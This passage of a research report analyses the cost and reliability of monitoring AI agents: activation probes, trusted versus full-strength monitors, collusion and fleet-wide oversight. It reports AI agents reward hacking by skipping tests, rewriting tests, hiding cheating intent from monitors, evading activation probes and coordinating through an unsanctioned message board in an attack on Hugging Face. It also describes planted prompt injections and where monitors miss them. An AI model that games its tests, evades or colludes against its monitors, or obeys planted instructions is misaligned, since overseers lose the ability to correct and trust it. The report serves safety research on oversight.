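| DART, as tested | The model rereads the conversation at each step | 0.14 to 0.56 seconds per step |
| MCAIR | A small calculation per step | Almost nothing until an alarm, then up to eight model calls per run |

### Who can use a probe

Only someone who runs a model can read its activations. A company that rents a closed model receives only text, so it cannot build a probe for that model, even one that would need very little compute. The provider can run a probe instead, but the provider decides what to look for. It is likely to look for weapons or hacking, and less likely to look for breaches of a particular customer's refund rules.

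A customer could also give the closed agent's transcript to an open model and probe that model's activations. In *The Agent Knew*, a probe on Qwen3.8 detected violations in gpt-oss's runs with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.78 for a probe on gpt-oss itself. However, this approach loses most of the saving because the open model has to process the whole transcript. The customer may also have only a summary of the agent's reasoning to give the open model.

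### Labelled examples and unfamiliar behaviour

A probe has to be fitted to examples, whereas a reasoning monitor can start from written instructions. Anthropic's 2025 probes used about 70,000 artificial prompts. Xu and colleagues labelled 3,210 runs, mostly by checking the final reports by hand. DART needed only 60 runs to fit each probe and 40 to set its threshold. The developer has to fit a new probe for every new model, because the activations of different models don't correspond. For a company that changes models often, this work may cost more than the compute.

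Probes can also fail on behaviour that differs from their examples. The probe in *The Agent Knew* did not fire when attackers planted an instruction signed in the user's name, because it had learned to detect an agent's belief that an action was unauthorised, and these agents believed the user had asked for it. DART has almost the opposite weakness. It flagged a harmless planted instruction 98% of the time, but when the harmful action was the agent's own decision, its AUC was only 0.65 to 0.71, even on the more capable models. This may be because DART reads the activations when new text arrives, whereas the more successful probe reads them after the agent has decided what to do.

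Some evidence suggests that developers can fix such gaps quickly. After the researchers refitted the silent probe on 29 tasks with planted instructions, it helped cut successful attacks on new tasks from 11.7% to 5.7% for Gemma and from 28.5% to 17.5% for gpt-oss. The original probe also detected violations in types of task it had not been trained on, with an AUC of 0.81. But refitting helps only after someone has noticed the new behaviour, for instance through random checks like OpenAI's. OpenAI says it has found no real cases of deliberate sabotage, so a probe for sabotage would have to be trained on artificial ones.

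An agent might also learn to evade the probe. *The Agent Knew* did not test this, but it cites two earlier papers in which models learned to evade monitors that read their activations. The risk is greatest if a developer uses the probe's score as a training signal, which is why OpenAI keeps its monitors' results out of the reward.

### A score without an explanation

A reviewer cannot tell from a probe's score what the agent did wrong. A reasoning monitor writes a possibly mistaken explanation that a person can compare with the transcript. The lack of an explanation matters less in a cascade, because a later stage can investigate and write one. But if the probe can block an action by itself, neither the user nor the agent would know what to change.

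DART's total score is the sum of the changes caused by each message or tool result, so it can identify the text that raised the score most. With five of the six models, that text was a planted instruction in 78% to 83% of attacks, compared with 22% to 30% for a random choice. This helps less when a harmful task is split across several messages, because no single message is responsible for the harm.

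Showing the suspicious text to the agent can also backfire. DART responds to an alarm by quoting the text back with a warning not to follow it. Larger models mostly obeyed the warning, but Qwen3-8B often followed the quoted instruction. In one set of 15 attempts to steal data, 33% succeeded without DART and 87% succeeded with it. Replacing the text with a note that it had been withheld reduced this to zero, but in other tests agents usually finished less of their legitimate work that way.

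## Small trusted monitors and full-strength monitors

A probe cannot explain the alarms it raises, so a language model usually has to read the transcript and judge it. Developers can use a trusted monitor, a model they believe will not work against its overseers, either because it is too weak to do so or because they have tested it well enough. The alternative is a full-strength monitor, which is about as capable as the agent it watches. It can interpret more of what the agent does, but it may share the agent's faults, especially if both are the same model.

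### Small, old, cheap and trusted

People often describe trusted monitors as small, old or cheap, but a model can have any of these properties without the others.

Developers often make small models by distillation, training them to imitate larger ones. If a company distils its monitor from the model that runs its agents, the monitor may inherit the agents' faults, in which case its small size is no reason to trust it.

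People have had more time to use an old model and find its faults, but it may cost more than its successors. GPT-4, for example, costs more per token than the more capable GPT-5 models. A newer model can also cost more. GPT-6 Astra costs more than 40 times as much per token as the small GPT-5.6 Luna from the previous generation, at the prices in Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*.

A monitor's cost also depends on how much it reads and writes. A monitor running on Luna that reads 2,000 tokens and writes 7,000 tokens of reasoning costs about 0.9 cents per check, slightly more than Claude Opus 5.5 costs to give a one-word verdict on the same text.

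The developer judges whether a model can be trusted. A judgement based on the model's weakness applies only to models well below the frontier, while one based on testing could also apply to a large and expensive model.

### The objection to OpenAI's monitor

In March 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its most capable models was monitoring its coding agents. A critic publicly objected that OpenAI was using its latest AI to monitor itself, even though people monitor AI because they don't trust it. The critic argued that if the model began to scheme, it could decide not to report what it saw.

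Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, agreed that the company needed to watch for and measure collusion. But he thought it made sense for now to rely mainly on the strongest models, partly because the main fault OpenAI had seen was an obsession with completing the task or appearing to complete it. He added that OpenAI checks every run several times with different monitors, including older models.

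The critic's case for a trusted monitor has three premises: a monitor as strong as the agent may share its aims, a weaker one is less able to act on such aims, and a weaker one can still detect enough faults. Williams's case for strong monitors assumes that they detect more faults, that the faults are over-eagerness rather than collusion, and that strong models are affordable. Some new models are affordable, but Astra is less so.

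### Whether a strong monitor would cover for the agent

An over-eager agent may skip a required approval to finish its task, but a monitor's task is to find violations, so over-eagerness would probably lead it to raise too many alarms rather than stay silent. The critic's worry applies to aims that outlast a single run, such as avoiding being replaced. OpenAI had seen no evidence of such aims, and Williams accepted "myopic" as a better description of the goals OpenAI had seen.

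One of OpenAI's own examples is harder to classify. An agent that had been asked "What is the time" hundreds of times began replying with instructions to delete the user's security keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attack, while others in the discussion thought the model was trying to stop the questions. The claim that OpenAI has seen no scheming therefore depends partly on how people interpret ambiguous transcripts.

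Four months later, OpenAI's agents cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face. The incident makes it harder to assume that copies of a model won't cooperate in breaking rules, although helping another agent with a task is different from covering for it as a monitor.

A monitor might also be lenient without intending to deceive. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested models that judge whether code is correct or a tool call is safe. The models judged an action more favourably when the conversation presented it as their own than when a user submitted it for review. An earlier version, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, covered ten models and 4,500 samples. After the researchers forced models to click a phishing link, the models rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

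The bias seems to come from how the conversation presents the action. According to a discussion of *Self-Attribution Bias*, the models showed little systematic leniency towards their own outputs when all cues about authorship were removed. A separate monitor that is given the transcript to review should therefore avoid most of the bias, even if it is the same model as the agent.

A developer can get a full-strength opinion cheaply by asking the agent itself, but this presents the actions as the agent's own, which is when the bias appears. The check is cheap because the question goes at the end of the agent's conversation, which the provider has already cached. In the illustrative run of 100 steps, with cached text at a tenth of the normal price, one check at the end would cost the same as reading 10,000 new tokens, while a separate monitor without a cache would have to read 100,000.

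Models may also recognise their own writing without being told. *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction* reports that training a model to better recognise its own text tripled its rate of collusion. This doesn't show how often ordinary monitors collude, but it suggests that hiding the agent's writing style could help. If a model priced the same as the agent reworded the 200 tokens the agent writes per step in the example, generating the new text alone would cost about 14% as much as running the agent. The tool calls would have to stay unchanged, since rewording a command could remove the evidence.

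Copies of a model can also make the same honest mistake. If an agent wrongly concludes that a user has authorised a deletion, a monitor with the same training may misread the request too. Most of the misses Anthropic examined in auto mode were mistakes like this about whether the user had consented. A monitor with different training might catch some of them, even if it were less capable overall.

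### Whether a weak monitor could do the same

A weaker model is less likely to be able to deliberately clear an agent's harmful transcripts without being caught, particularly if it has to answer without reasoning. Clearing a transcript takes almost no skill, because the verdict may be a single word, but choosing which ones to clear is difficult. Developers can mix known violations into the traffic to catch a monitor that lets them through. The monitor would therefore have to identify actions that served an aim it shared with the agent, distinguish real cases from planted ones, and write a plausible explanation if the developer required one, all without an earlier agreement with the agent.

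This is a good reason to think a weak monitor won't deceive its overseers, but such a monitor may still be easy to deceive. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) both report that deliberate attempts to get past monitors have sometimes succeeded. The critic's case therefore depends heavily on how much a weaker monitor can detect.

### How much a weaker monitor catches

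Early evidence was encouraging. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to monitor a much more capable reasoning model during its training. The reasoning model had to add features to software so that all the tests passed. It found two ways of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly: exiting the program before all the tests had run, and making the software skip tests. The researchers could find both tricks afterwards with a simple text search and compare the results with GPT-4o's alarms.

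| What GPT-4o could read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Caught overall | Alarms that matched either trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and final outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, final outputs and chain of thought | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Access to the agent's reasoning cut the share of missed cases from 40% to 5%. The agent often wrote that it intended to get around the tests, so GPT-4o didn't have to work this out from the code. The even weaker GPT-4o-mini also caught some of the hacking. The last column probably understates the monitor's accuracy, because some of the other alarms were about different hacks.

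These models are now old, and the two tricks were crude and very common. The researchers noticed the early exits at about the same time as the monitor detected them. They rarely found hacks the monitor had missed, but they described this as anecdotal and wanted a more systematic study.

OpenAI's later *Monitoring Monitorability* used 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Some evaluations changed something in the agent's situation, such as by adding a hint, and tested whether a monitor could tell why the agent's behaviour had changed. Others tested whether the monitor could identify the method the agent used to solve a problem, or tell whether the agent had cheated.

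OpenAI compared many monitors watching the same agent, GPT-5 Thinking. Larger and more capable monitors generally did better, and reasoning monitors improved when they reasoned for longer. In another test, with the smaller o4-mini as the agent, longer reasoning helped monitors more if they could read the agent's chain of thought.

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) explains that monitoring can fail because the agent's reasoning lacks the relevant information or because the monitor can't interpret that reasoning. For example, an agent doing long multiplication need not write that 2 × 2 = 4, because the monitor can fill in that step. A weaker monitor has less knowledge in common with the agent, so it may be unable to follow an expert agent that leaves out a harder step.

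A monitor's size is only a rough guide to its ability. *Can weak AI watch strong AI* (Pereverzev, 2026) reports a small pilot in which several models monitored Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 20 programming tasks. Eight runs counted as harmful. In three, the agent read files containing passwords or other secrets, and in four it added a backdoor (a hidden way into the program) that the user had described as a documented feature. The eighth involved reward hacking.

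| Monitor | Secrets read, caught out of 3 | Backdoors caught, out of 4 | Reward hacking caught, out of 1 | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 | 0 | 1 | 42% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 58% |

Qwen3.6 found most of the backdoors even though it is smaller than Qwen3 32B, an earlier model from the same family. It also beat Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters. The high false alarm rates for Llama 3.3 70B and Haiku are misleading. When Pereverzev read their explanations, he found they had mostly flagged runs in which Sonnet rewrote the tests. He had labelled these runs harmless, but came to think the monitors were right to flag them.

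The pilot is too small to rank the monitors reliably, but it is better evidence that their performance varies with the type of fault. Most monitors detected that an agent had read a password file it didn't need, but only Qwen3.6 flagged a backdoor that the user had asked for.

Better procedures can make up for some of a monitor's weakness. *How does information access affect LLM monitors* tested a method that first extracts the relevant information from a transcript, then evaluates it. In one environment, GPT-4.1 mini detected 16.8 percentage points more sabotage with this method than with the next-best one. The gain varied, and in some settings the method did only about as well as the alternatives.

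*No One Monitor Fits All* found that better monitoring strategies mostly helped stronger models, while weaker ones such as GPT-4o-mini gained little from any of them. On reward hacking tasks, reading the agent's reasoning could mislead the monitor. The best strategy on average was a debate between two models, in which the judge saw their arguments but not the transcript. A debate uses more compute than a single verdict, so a developer would have to compare it with the compute needed to run a stronger monitor.

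METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) also found that detection accuracy depended on the relative strength of the monitor and the agent. A trusted monitor that is adequate today could therefore become inadequate as agents improve, so developers would need to retest it with each new agent.

### When the agent's reasoning reveals less

In the March exchange, Williams said that OpenAI's models seemed very monitorable and unable to control their chains of thought. He therefore expected monitors to notice if a model planned to evade them, at least in the near term. This argument was weaker by September, because OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra could control its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it.

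Astra's monitorability was significantly lower than Sol's at most output lengths, even when the monitor had the full context, according to the system card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that the decline appears in OpenAI's standard evaluations, so it isn't limited to tests that push the model to hide something. Guan and colleagues traced an apparent fall in monitorability during one training run to random noise, but OpenAI adopted a more reliable method in April 2026, which makes the same mistake less likely with Astra.

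The decline probably hurts trusted monitors at least as much as full-strength ones. GPT-4o missed eight times as many hacks when it couldn't read the agent's reasoning, because it then had to infer the agent's intention from code. A stronger monitor is more likely to infer it correctly. The decline is a problem for Williams's view that monitors will notice plans to evade them, but it also makes OpenAI's strongest models harder to replace with weaker ones.

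It also makes good results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may have behaved better, or its reasoning may have contained less evidence for the monitor to detect. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability and should be considered alongside the limits of monitoring.

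Future models may reveal still less of their reasoning. Astra uses looped Transformers, which run text through some of the same layers more than once to do more computation for each token they write. Safety experts interviewed for Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

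### The monitorability tax

Developers can keep an agent's reasoning informative if they accept drawbacks such as a slightly weaker model or more expensive inference, which Baker and colleagues call a monitorability tax. They trained an agent to avoid reasoning that a monitor flagged. At first the agent became more capable without cheating more, but with further training it learned to cheat without writing down its intention. A developer who avoids this kind of training gives up the early gains but keeps a chain of thought that monitors can use.

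OpenAI later measured another form of the tax. It trained a family of models whose pretraining compute ranged over a factor of 100, and compared their monitorability at equal levels of capability. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match the capability of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. One likely reason is that a larger model can do more of its reasoning in its activations, which a monitor that reads only text can't access.

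Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters solves a task with 1,000 tokens of reasoning, and one with 20 billion needs 8,000. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the smaller model uses 60% more compute. Even if it generates tokens three times as fast, it takes about 2.7 times as long. The extra compute and time come from running the agent, so a developer who looked only at the cost ratio would miss them.

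OpenAI's comparison left out the time a task takes, which could be the larger problem for interactive agents. OpenAI also trained each model only once and measured capability on maths, science and coding. The results show the trade-off exists, but the size of the tax could be quite different for agents that browse the web or manage files.

Asking the agent follow-up questions may take less compute. OpenAI asked its models questions such as whether they had done anything "sketchy", and gave the monitor both the answers and the new reasoning. This generally improved monitorability, especially when the agent had reasoned only briefly beforehand. The answers alone helped less, because the models revealed more in their reasoning than in what they told the user. A developer can limit these questions to suspicious runs, so the compute needed depends on the escalation rate. OpenAI describes the results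 as preliminary.

### Using both kinds of monitor

A developer can run a trusted monitor alongside a full-strength one, as OpenAI does with its older models. Suppose the trusted monitor catches 60% of harmful actions. The full-strength monitor catches 90% if it is honest and none if it covers for the agent. The table compares several ways of using them, assuming the two monitors make independent mistakes when both are honest.

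| Monitoring | Caught if the full-strength monitor is honest | Caught if it covers for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted monitor alone | 60% | 60% |
| Full-strength monitor alone | 90% | 0% |
| Both, and either can raise an alarm | 96% | 60% |
| Trusted monitor screens, full-strength monitor decides | 54% | 0% |

If the developer can run only one monitor, the full-strength monitor catches more on average with these figures unless the chance of collusion is above one in three. But a model that deliberately covers for an agent may be hiding something much worse than an over-eager deletion. If the harm in that case were ten times as great, the trusted monitor would prevent more harm on average once the chance of collusion exceeded one in 21. Williams and his critic could therefore agree that collusion is unlikely and still choose different monitors.

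A developer can run both monitors instead of choosing between them, and the trusted one may add little compute. In the earlier illustration of cost ratios, a full-strength monitor that read each step once used 14% as much compute as the agent. Adding a monitor at a fortieth of the price would raise the total to 16%. For a developer who already runs a full-strength monitor, the main drawback of adding a small one is likely to be its false alarms. If each monitor flags a different 1% of harmless actions, people have to review 2% of them.

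The benefit of combining monitors depends on their making different mistakes. In Pereverzev's pilot, according to his table, Haiku caught the one case of reward hacking that Qwen3.6 missed, so together they would have caught seven of the eight harmful runs. Two models distilled from the same parent are less likely to catch each other's misses. A trusted monitor from a different family may therefore improve the panel more than a slightly stronger one from the agent's own family.

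The monitors must also be able to raise alarms independently. If a cascade ends with a full-strength monitor, that monitor can dismiss anything the trusted one flags, so the trusted monitor gives no protection against collusion. Sending a random sample of dismissed alarms to a person would restore some of that protection. With a 5% sample, if the full-strength monitor dismissed 20 genuine alarms, there would be about a 64% chance that the person would review at least one of them.

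## How the budget grows when many agents interact

The compute needed for monitoring grows in proportion to the number of agents only if a monitor can evaluate each agent separately. When agents interact, the monitor may need several transcripts to evaluate one action, and a problem can spread to hundreds of agents before anyone responds. With many agents, even a monitor that is rarely wrong can raise more alarms than people have time to review.

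### From agents to pairs

A fleet of *n* agents contains *n* × (*n* − 1) / 2 pairs. Ten agents form 45 pairs, 100 form 4,950 and 1,200 form 719,400. Doubling the fleet doubles the number of transcripts but roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

If 1,200 runs like the one in the earlier example each produce a transcript of 100,000 tokens, a monitor that reads every transcript once reads 120 million tokens, which costs $480 at the price of Claude Opus 5.5. A monitor that compares every pair reads each transcript 1,199 times, or 144 billion tokens, for about $576,000. Caching helps less than usual because the monitor can keep only the first transcript of each pair in the cache while it goes through the others. The second is new text at that point in the prompt, so the cost falls only to about $300,000.

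Comparing pairs of agents may not be enough, because three agents can share a scheme that doesn't show up in any pair. With 1,200 agents, there are 287 million groups of three. The monitor also can't read everything together, since 120 million tokens is about 120 times the largest context window of current models.

Fleets of this size already exist. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board in July 2026. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, so a developer can't assume that agents with separate tasks won't act together. The evaluation had launched tens of thousands of agents, and nobody knew beforehand which ones would find each other. Monitoring every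 possible pair in a fleet of 20,000 would mean covering about 200 million pairs.

### Harm that no single transcript shows

Agents can cause harm together even if each agent's part looks innocent. For example, one agent might list the employees who can approve payments, another might copy the layout of a supplier's invoices, and a third might send a batch of emails. These are all ordinary office tasks, but together they could be steps in a fraud.

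Pramod and colleagues, whose benchmark includes harmful requests split across several messages, point out that an orchestrating agent can split a request across sub-agents in the same way. No single sub-agent's transcript then reveals the harm, but the transcripts together do. If the developer also runs the orchestrator, monitoring the orchestrator's transcript may be enough, because it contains all the requests. A company whose agents take jobs from someone else's orchestrator can see only the parts sent to its own agents.

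Some joint behaviour arises without anyone coordinating it. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical company with 45 customer service agents in three groups of 15, each monitored by a separate team. If every agent began to approve slightly more refunds, each might stay within its normal range while the company lost a lot of money. Detecting this takes very little compute, because the refunds only need to be added up, but the three teams must share their data.

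The July incident is weaker evidence for fleet-level monitoring than it first appears. The agents often wrote openly in their reasoning about the message board and the attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes preliminary tests in which the company ran the reviewer from its coding agent Codex on some of the transcripts. The reviewer, which judges one agent's requests at a time, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. A monitor that checks each agent separately could therefore probably have raised the first alarm, though it could not have revealed that hundreds of other agents were involved.

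Few experiments from 2025 or 2026, if any, compare per-agent with fleet-level monitoring at equal compute. *Red-Teaming Multi-Agent Attacks for Loss-of-Control Risks* (2026) tests reading agents' transcripts both separately and together, but treats joint reading as a best case because it assumes the monitor already knows which agents are working together. For a team of three whose transcripts fit into one prompt, joint reading takes about as much compute as separate reading. Finding those three among thousands of agents is the compute-intensive part, and the lower-compute designs below are mostly ways to find such groups.

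### Watching shared channels

Agents have to exchange information to coordinate, so a monitor can watch where they exchange it instead of comparing transcripts. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proposes dedicated monitors that read the messages between agents and can flag, clean up or block them. Developers then don't have to build a monitor into every agent.

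The saving is large when many agents read the same messages. If all 1,200 agents in the July incident had read all 70,000 messages and files, their transcripts would have contained 84 million copies. The real number was surely much lower, but a monitor on the board would have needed to read each message only once, however many agents might read it, so its work grows only with the number of messages posted.

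To watch a channel, the developer has to record who used it. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends logging the messages between agents with their times and routes, the agents' actions, and everything they read from or write to shared memory. An experiment in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) shows why the memory log matters. Four agents shared a store, and two of them saved a result under the same name, "eighth_term", so the second overwrote the first. When one of them looked up the entry, it found 77, noted that the value was wrong and submitted its own answer of 52. Its transcript alone would suggest a corrupted file, but the store's log shows that the other agent wrote the 77.

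In the same case, the experiment correctly records that one agent read another's entry, but the two agents were not cooperating. They had merely chosen the same name. An alarm on every such read would flag many accidents, so a monitor still has to judge what the agents did with the information.

A monitor that covers only approved channels also misses communication through improvised ones. OpenAI estimated that the main message board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication on the same internal service, but METR and OpenAI also found agents exchanging files and information elsewhere. A developer would therefore have to log every place where one agent can write and another can read, including places not designed for communication.

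Some experimental systems let agents communicate without text by passing activations directly from one model to another, which saves tokens and leaves nothing in the transcript. *Beyond the Transcript* (Kaur, Chari and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor for such exchanges in simulated auctions where some bidders secretly agreed to bid low. With 100 bidders, there are 9,900 possible routes from one bidder to another, and the monitor covered at most 0.2% of them, or about 20. Its AUC was at least 0.917 in auctions of up to 100 bidders.

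The 0.2% depends on knowing which exchanges to check. The researchers had arranged which colluding bidders would communicate in each round, and they assume that a real platform cannot record every possible exchange. The monitor also compares what a bidder did after a suspicious exchange with what it would have done without it, which requires a matching run in which the exchange was blocked or replaced. Such a run is easy to produce in a simulation, but in a real market each comparison would add compute.

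Activation probes can monitor a whole group of agents without comparing transcripts. A probe uses each agent's activations to give every message a score, and software combines the scores into one risk score for the group. The number of message scores grows only in proportion to the number of messages, and combining them takes almost no compute. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) used this approach to look for collusion in subgroups whose members were unknown. Probes trained on agents instructed to collude worked only partly in new settings, including ones where collusion emerged without instructions.

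Groups that are not colluding can also look as if they are. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) tests probes on agents that coordinate honestly in private, agents that refuse instructions to collude, and groups whose members all favour the same option because it is cheap. A large fleet would contain many such cases, and a probe that reacts to private contact or unusual agreement would flag some of them.

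### Summaries and samples

In another design, one model summarises each transcript, others summarise groups of those summaries, and a last one reads the group summaries. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tools that summarise, cluster and search records across agents so that people can follow events involving many agents.

In the example of 1,200 transcripts, suppose each summary is 1,000 tokens long and each group has 30 agents. The first level reads 120 million tokens, the second reads 1.2 million and the last reads 40,000. If a written token costs five times as much as a read one, writing the 1,240 summaries costs as much as reading another 6.2 million tokens. The total cost is about 6% more than that of reading each transcript once, and it grows in proportion to the number of agents.

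However, the first model has to choose what to include without information about what the other agents did. For example, a list of employees who can approve payments is worth mentioning only if another agent is copying invoices. A developer can reduce this problem by asking for the same facts every time, such as the files, accounts and people each agent dealt with, so ordinary software can look for overlaps.

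METR's investigation shows how much people depend on summaries at this scale. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI on the roughly 1,300 transcripts. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 130,000 hours, or 65 years of full-time work, to read them all. AI models could read them once in under seven minutes at the rate limit the researchers eventually had.

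The researchers therefore left most of the reading to AI agents, which often managed further agents. These produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the researchers had difficulty checking. One agent missed a large amount of data for an early chart. Another summarised an obviously deceptive code change without making clear that it was deceptive. The analysis ran mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had sometimes misled the researchers on purpose.

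Sampling directly reduces the amount of reading. Srikumar and Nguyen note that network engineers once faced a similar problem and began recording only a sample of traffic, such as one data packet in 1,000. They suggest that companies log the riskiest uses of agents in detail and the rest more lightly. But the records often belong to several companies that don't share them.

How well sampling works depends on how many agents are involved. If 700 agents take part, a monitor that reads a random 5% of transcripts will read about 35 of theirs. A sample of one in 1,000 would still have about a 50% chance of including at least one. If only two agents are involved, the monitor may need both transcripts, and a 5% sample has only a one in 400 chance of including both. Sampling whole groups, such as all the agents that used the same folder, raises that chance to one in 20 without any more reading, if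 the two agents are in the same group.

### Placing checks where they reveal most

A developer can also choose which parts of a run to observe. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSoV*, borrow a method from manufacturing, where engineers have to decide which points on a production line need sensors. AgentSoV divides a run into stages, such as finding facts, reasoning about them and writing the answer. It turns each stage's output into a few numbers and fits two equations to runs without faults:

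state = *F* × previous state + *B* × new input + *H* × fault + noise

measurement = *C* × state + noise

The state is a list of numbers describing the run at that stage. *F* determines how much of a deviation carries over from the previous stage, and *B* determines the effect of new information. *H* describes how a fault enters the state, and *C* describes which parts of the state show up in the output. The fault is zero while AgentSoV learns what normal runs look like. Multiplying the matrices then gives how a fault at one stage would affect the output of every later stage.

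To place its checks, AgentSoV looks for the set of stages that best distinguishes the possible faults. Formally, it maximises

log det(sum of *I* over the chosen stages + a small constant)

where *I* is a matrix that measures how much a stage's output reveals about each fault, and the constant (times the identity matrix) keeps the calculation stable. Two outputs that reveal the same faults add little to each other, so the method tends to choose outputs that differ. Suppose an agent searches the web and passes what it finds to a second agent, which works out the answer. If the answer is wrong, the final output may not reveal which agent made the mistake, but the search agent's output might.

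Zhang and colleagues tested whether the method could find the source of a run's failure. The table compares it with guessing and with the best of three ways of prompting GPT-5.5 to read the run.

| Test | What the method has to find | Random guess | GPT-5.5 | AgentSoV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (a chain of tool calls) | The faulty step | 12% | 17% | 38% |
| Magentic-One (an orchestrator with several workers) | The faulty step | 14% | 32% | 39% |
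| AEGIS (a branching network of agents) | Exactly which agents were at fault | 9% | 17% | 47% |

On Magentic-One, observing 10% of the stages worked as well as observing all of them, but BFCL needed wider coverage. On AEGIS, ignoring either of two particular agents improved the diagnosis, apparently because their output obscured the signs of a fault. On BFCL, AgentSoV used no tokens and took about 0.02 seconds per run, compared with 2.7 to 16 seconds for GPT-5.5.

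The 10% figure means that observing a tenth of the stages was enough to match a method that finds the faulty step only about 39% of the time. AgentSoV also starts from runs that have already failed, whereas a monitor has to pick out a few harmful runs from thousands of normal ones. The tests involved errors rather than agents trying to avoid detection, and such an agent could do its harm at a stage nobody observes. A developer using this kind of placement would therefore still need random checks at the other stages. No standard test yet exists for how to place monitors within a fixed budget.

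*Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) reduces compute in a different way, by giving a small model a map of which agents pass information to which. The map helped the small model more than it helped the larger GPT-5.4, probably because it kept the small model from misunderstanding the structure before looking for the fault. Another model draws the map once, and the developer can reuse it for every run, so the saving grows with use. Like AgentSoV, this method suits a system whose structure stays the same. The agents in July invented their structure as they went along, so an old map would have left out the board.

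### Half an hour of a fleet's work

Even a well-placed check leaves a delay between the alarm and the response. In the 30 minutes that OpenAI allows for an alert, an agent that acts every six seconds takes 300 actions, and 1,200 such agents take 360,000. If the responders then use their full half hour to rule out a false alarm, the total reaches 720,000 actions.

The number of agents involved can also grow in that time. According to METR, more than 50 agents joined the main message board within a few hours of its first message, and they sent more than a thousand messages. If "a few hours" means three, the number of agents doubled about every half hour. A response quick enough for one agent could then arrive when twice as many were involved.

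Stopping the agent that caused the alarm may achieve little, because the others can still read what it posted, so responders have to be able to stop a group. OpenAI says it is building tools to find and halt all evaluations of a given kind, or all those that use a given agent or task. It is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if the people alerted don't respond.

A false alarm wastes more agent time when it pauses a whole group. Pausing 1,200 agents for half an hour loses 600 hours of agent time. One false alarm a day would take up about 2% of the fleet's working time, which is tolerable, but ten would take up about 20%. The developer could instead block only the shared channel or cut off network access while people investigate, so most agents could continue work that didn't depend on either.

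### How few alarms are real

A thousand agents that each act every six seconds take 14.4 million actions a day. Suppose one action in 100,000 is harmful, or 144 a day, and the monitor catches 90% of them. The table uses two false-positive rates from Anthropic's systems, 0.4% from auto mode and 0.05% from the classifiers that screen conversations for help with weapons. Those systems mostly block or refuse without asking a person, so the table illustrates what would happen if a person spent five minutes on every alarm.

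| | False-positive rate of 0.4% | False-positive rate of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms a day | 57,600 | 7,200 |
| Hours spent on false alarms | 4,800 | 600 |
| People needed, at eight hours each | 600 | 75 |
| Real alarms a day | 130 | 130 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1 in 445 | 1 in 57 |

The last row follows from a standard formula:

share of alarms that are real = *p* × *d* / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

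where *p* is the share of actions that are harmful, *d* is the share of those that the monitor catches and *f* is the false-positive rate. When harm is very rare, *f* matters far more than *d*. Catching every harmful action instead of 90% would add 14 real alarms a day. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about nine in a million.

Tests tend to make monitoring look easier, because they contain much more harm than ordinary use. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a probe monitors agents recruited to leak information, and 24% of the calls it flags are real leaks. If leaks were a thousand times rarer, nearly all the calls the same probe flagged would be false alarms.

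Giving an AI overseer more to read can also increase false alarms. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that a detailed account of how work was done reduced the share of errors the overseer missed from 1.4% to zero, but raised its false alarm rate from 39% to 60%. In a test where half the work was flawed, the detailed account was worth having if a missed error was worse than about 15 false alarms. If the same rates held in a fleet where one action in 100,000 was harmful, the account would be worth having only if missing a harmful action was worse than about 1.5 million false alarms. Labelling each piece of evidence with the option it described cut false alarms by up to 32 percentage points and added almost no overhead.

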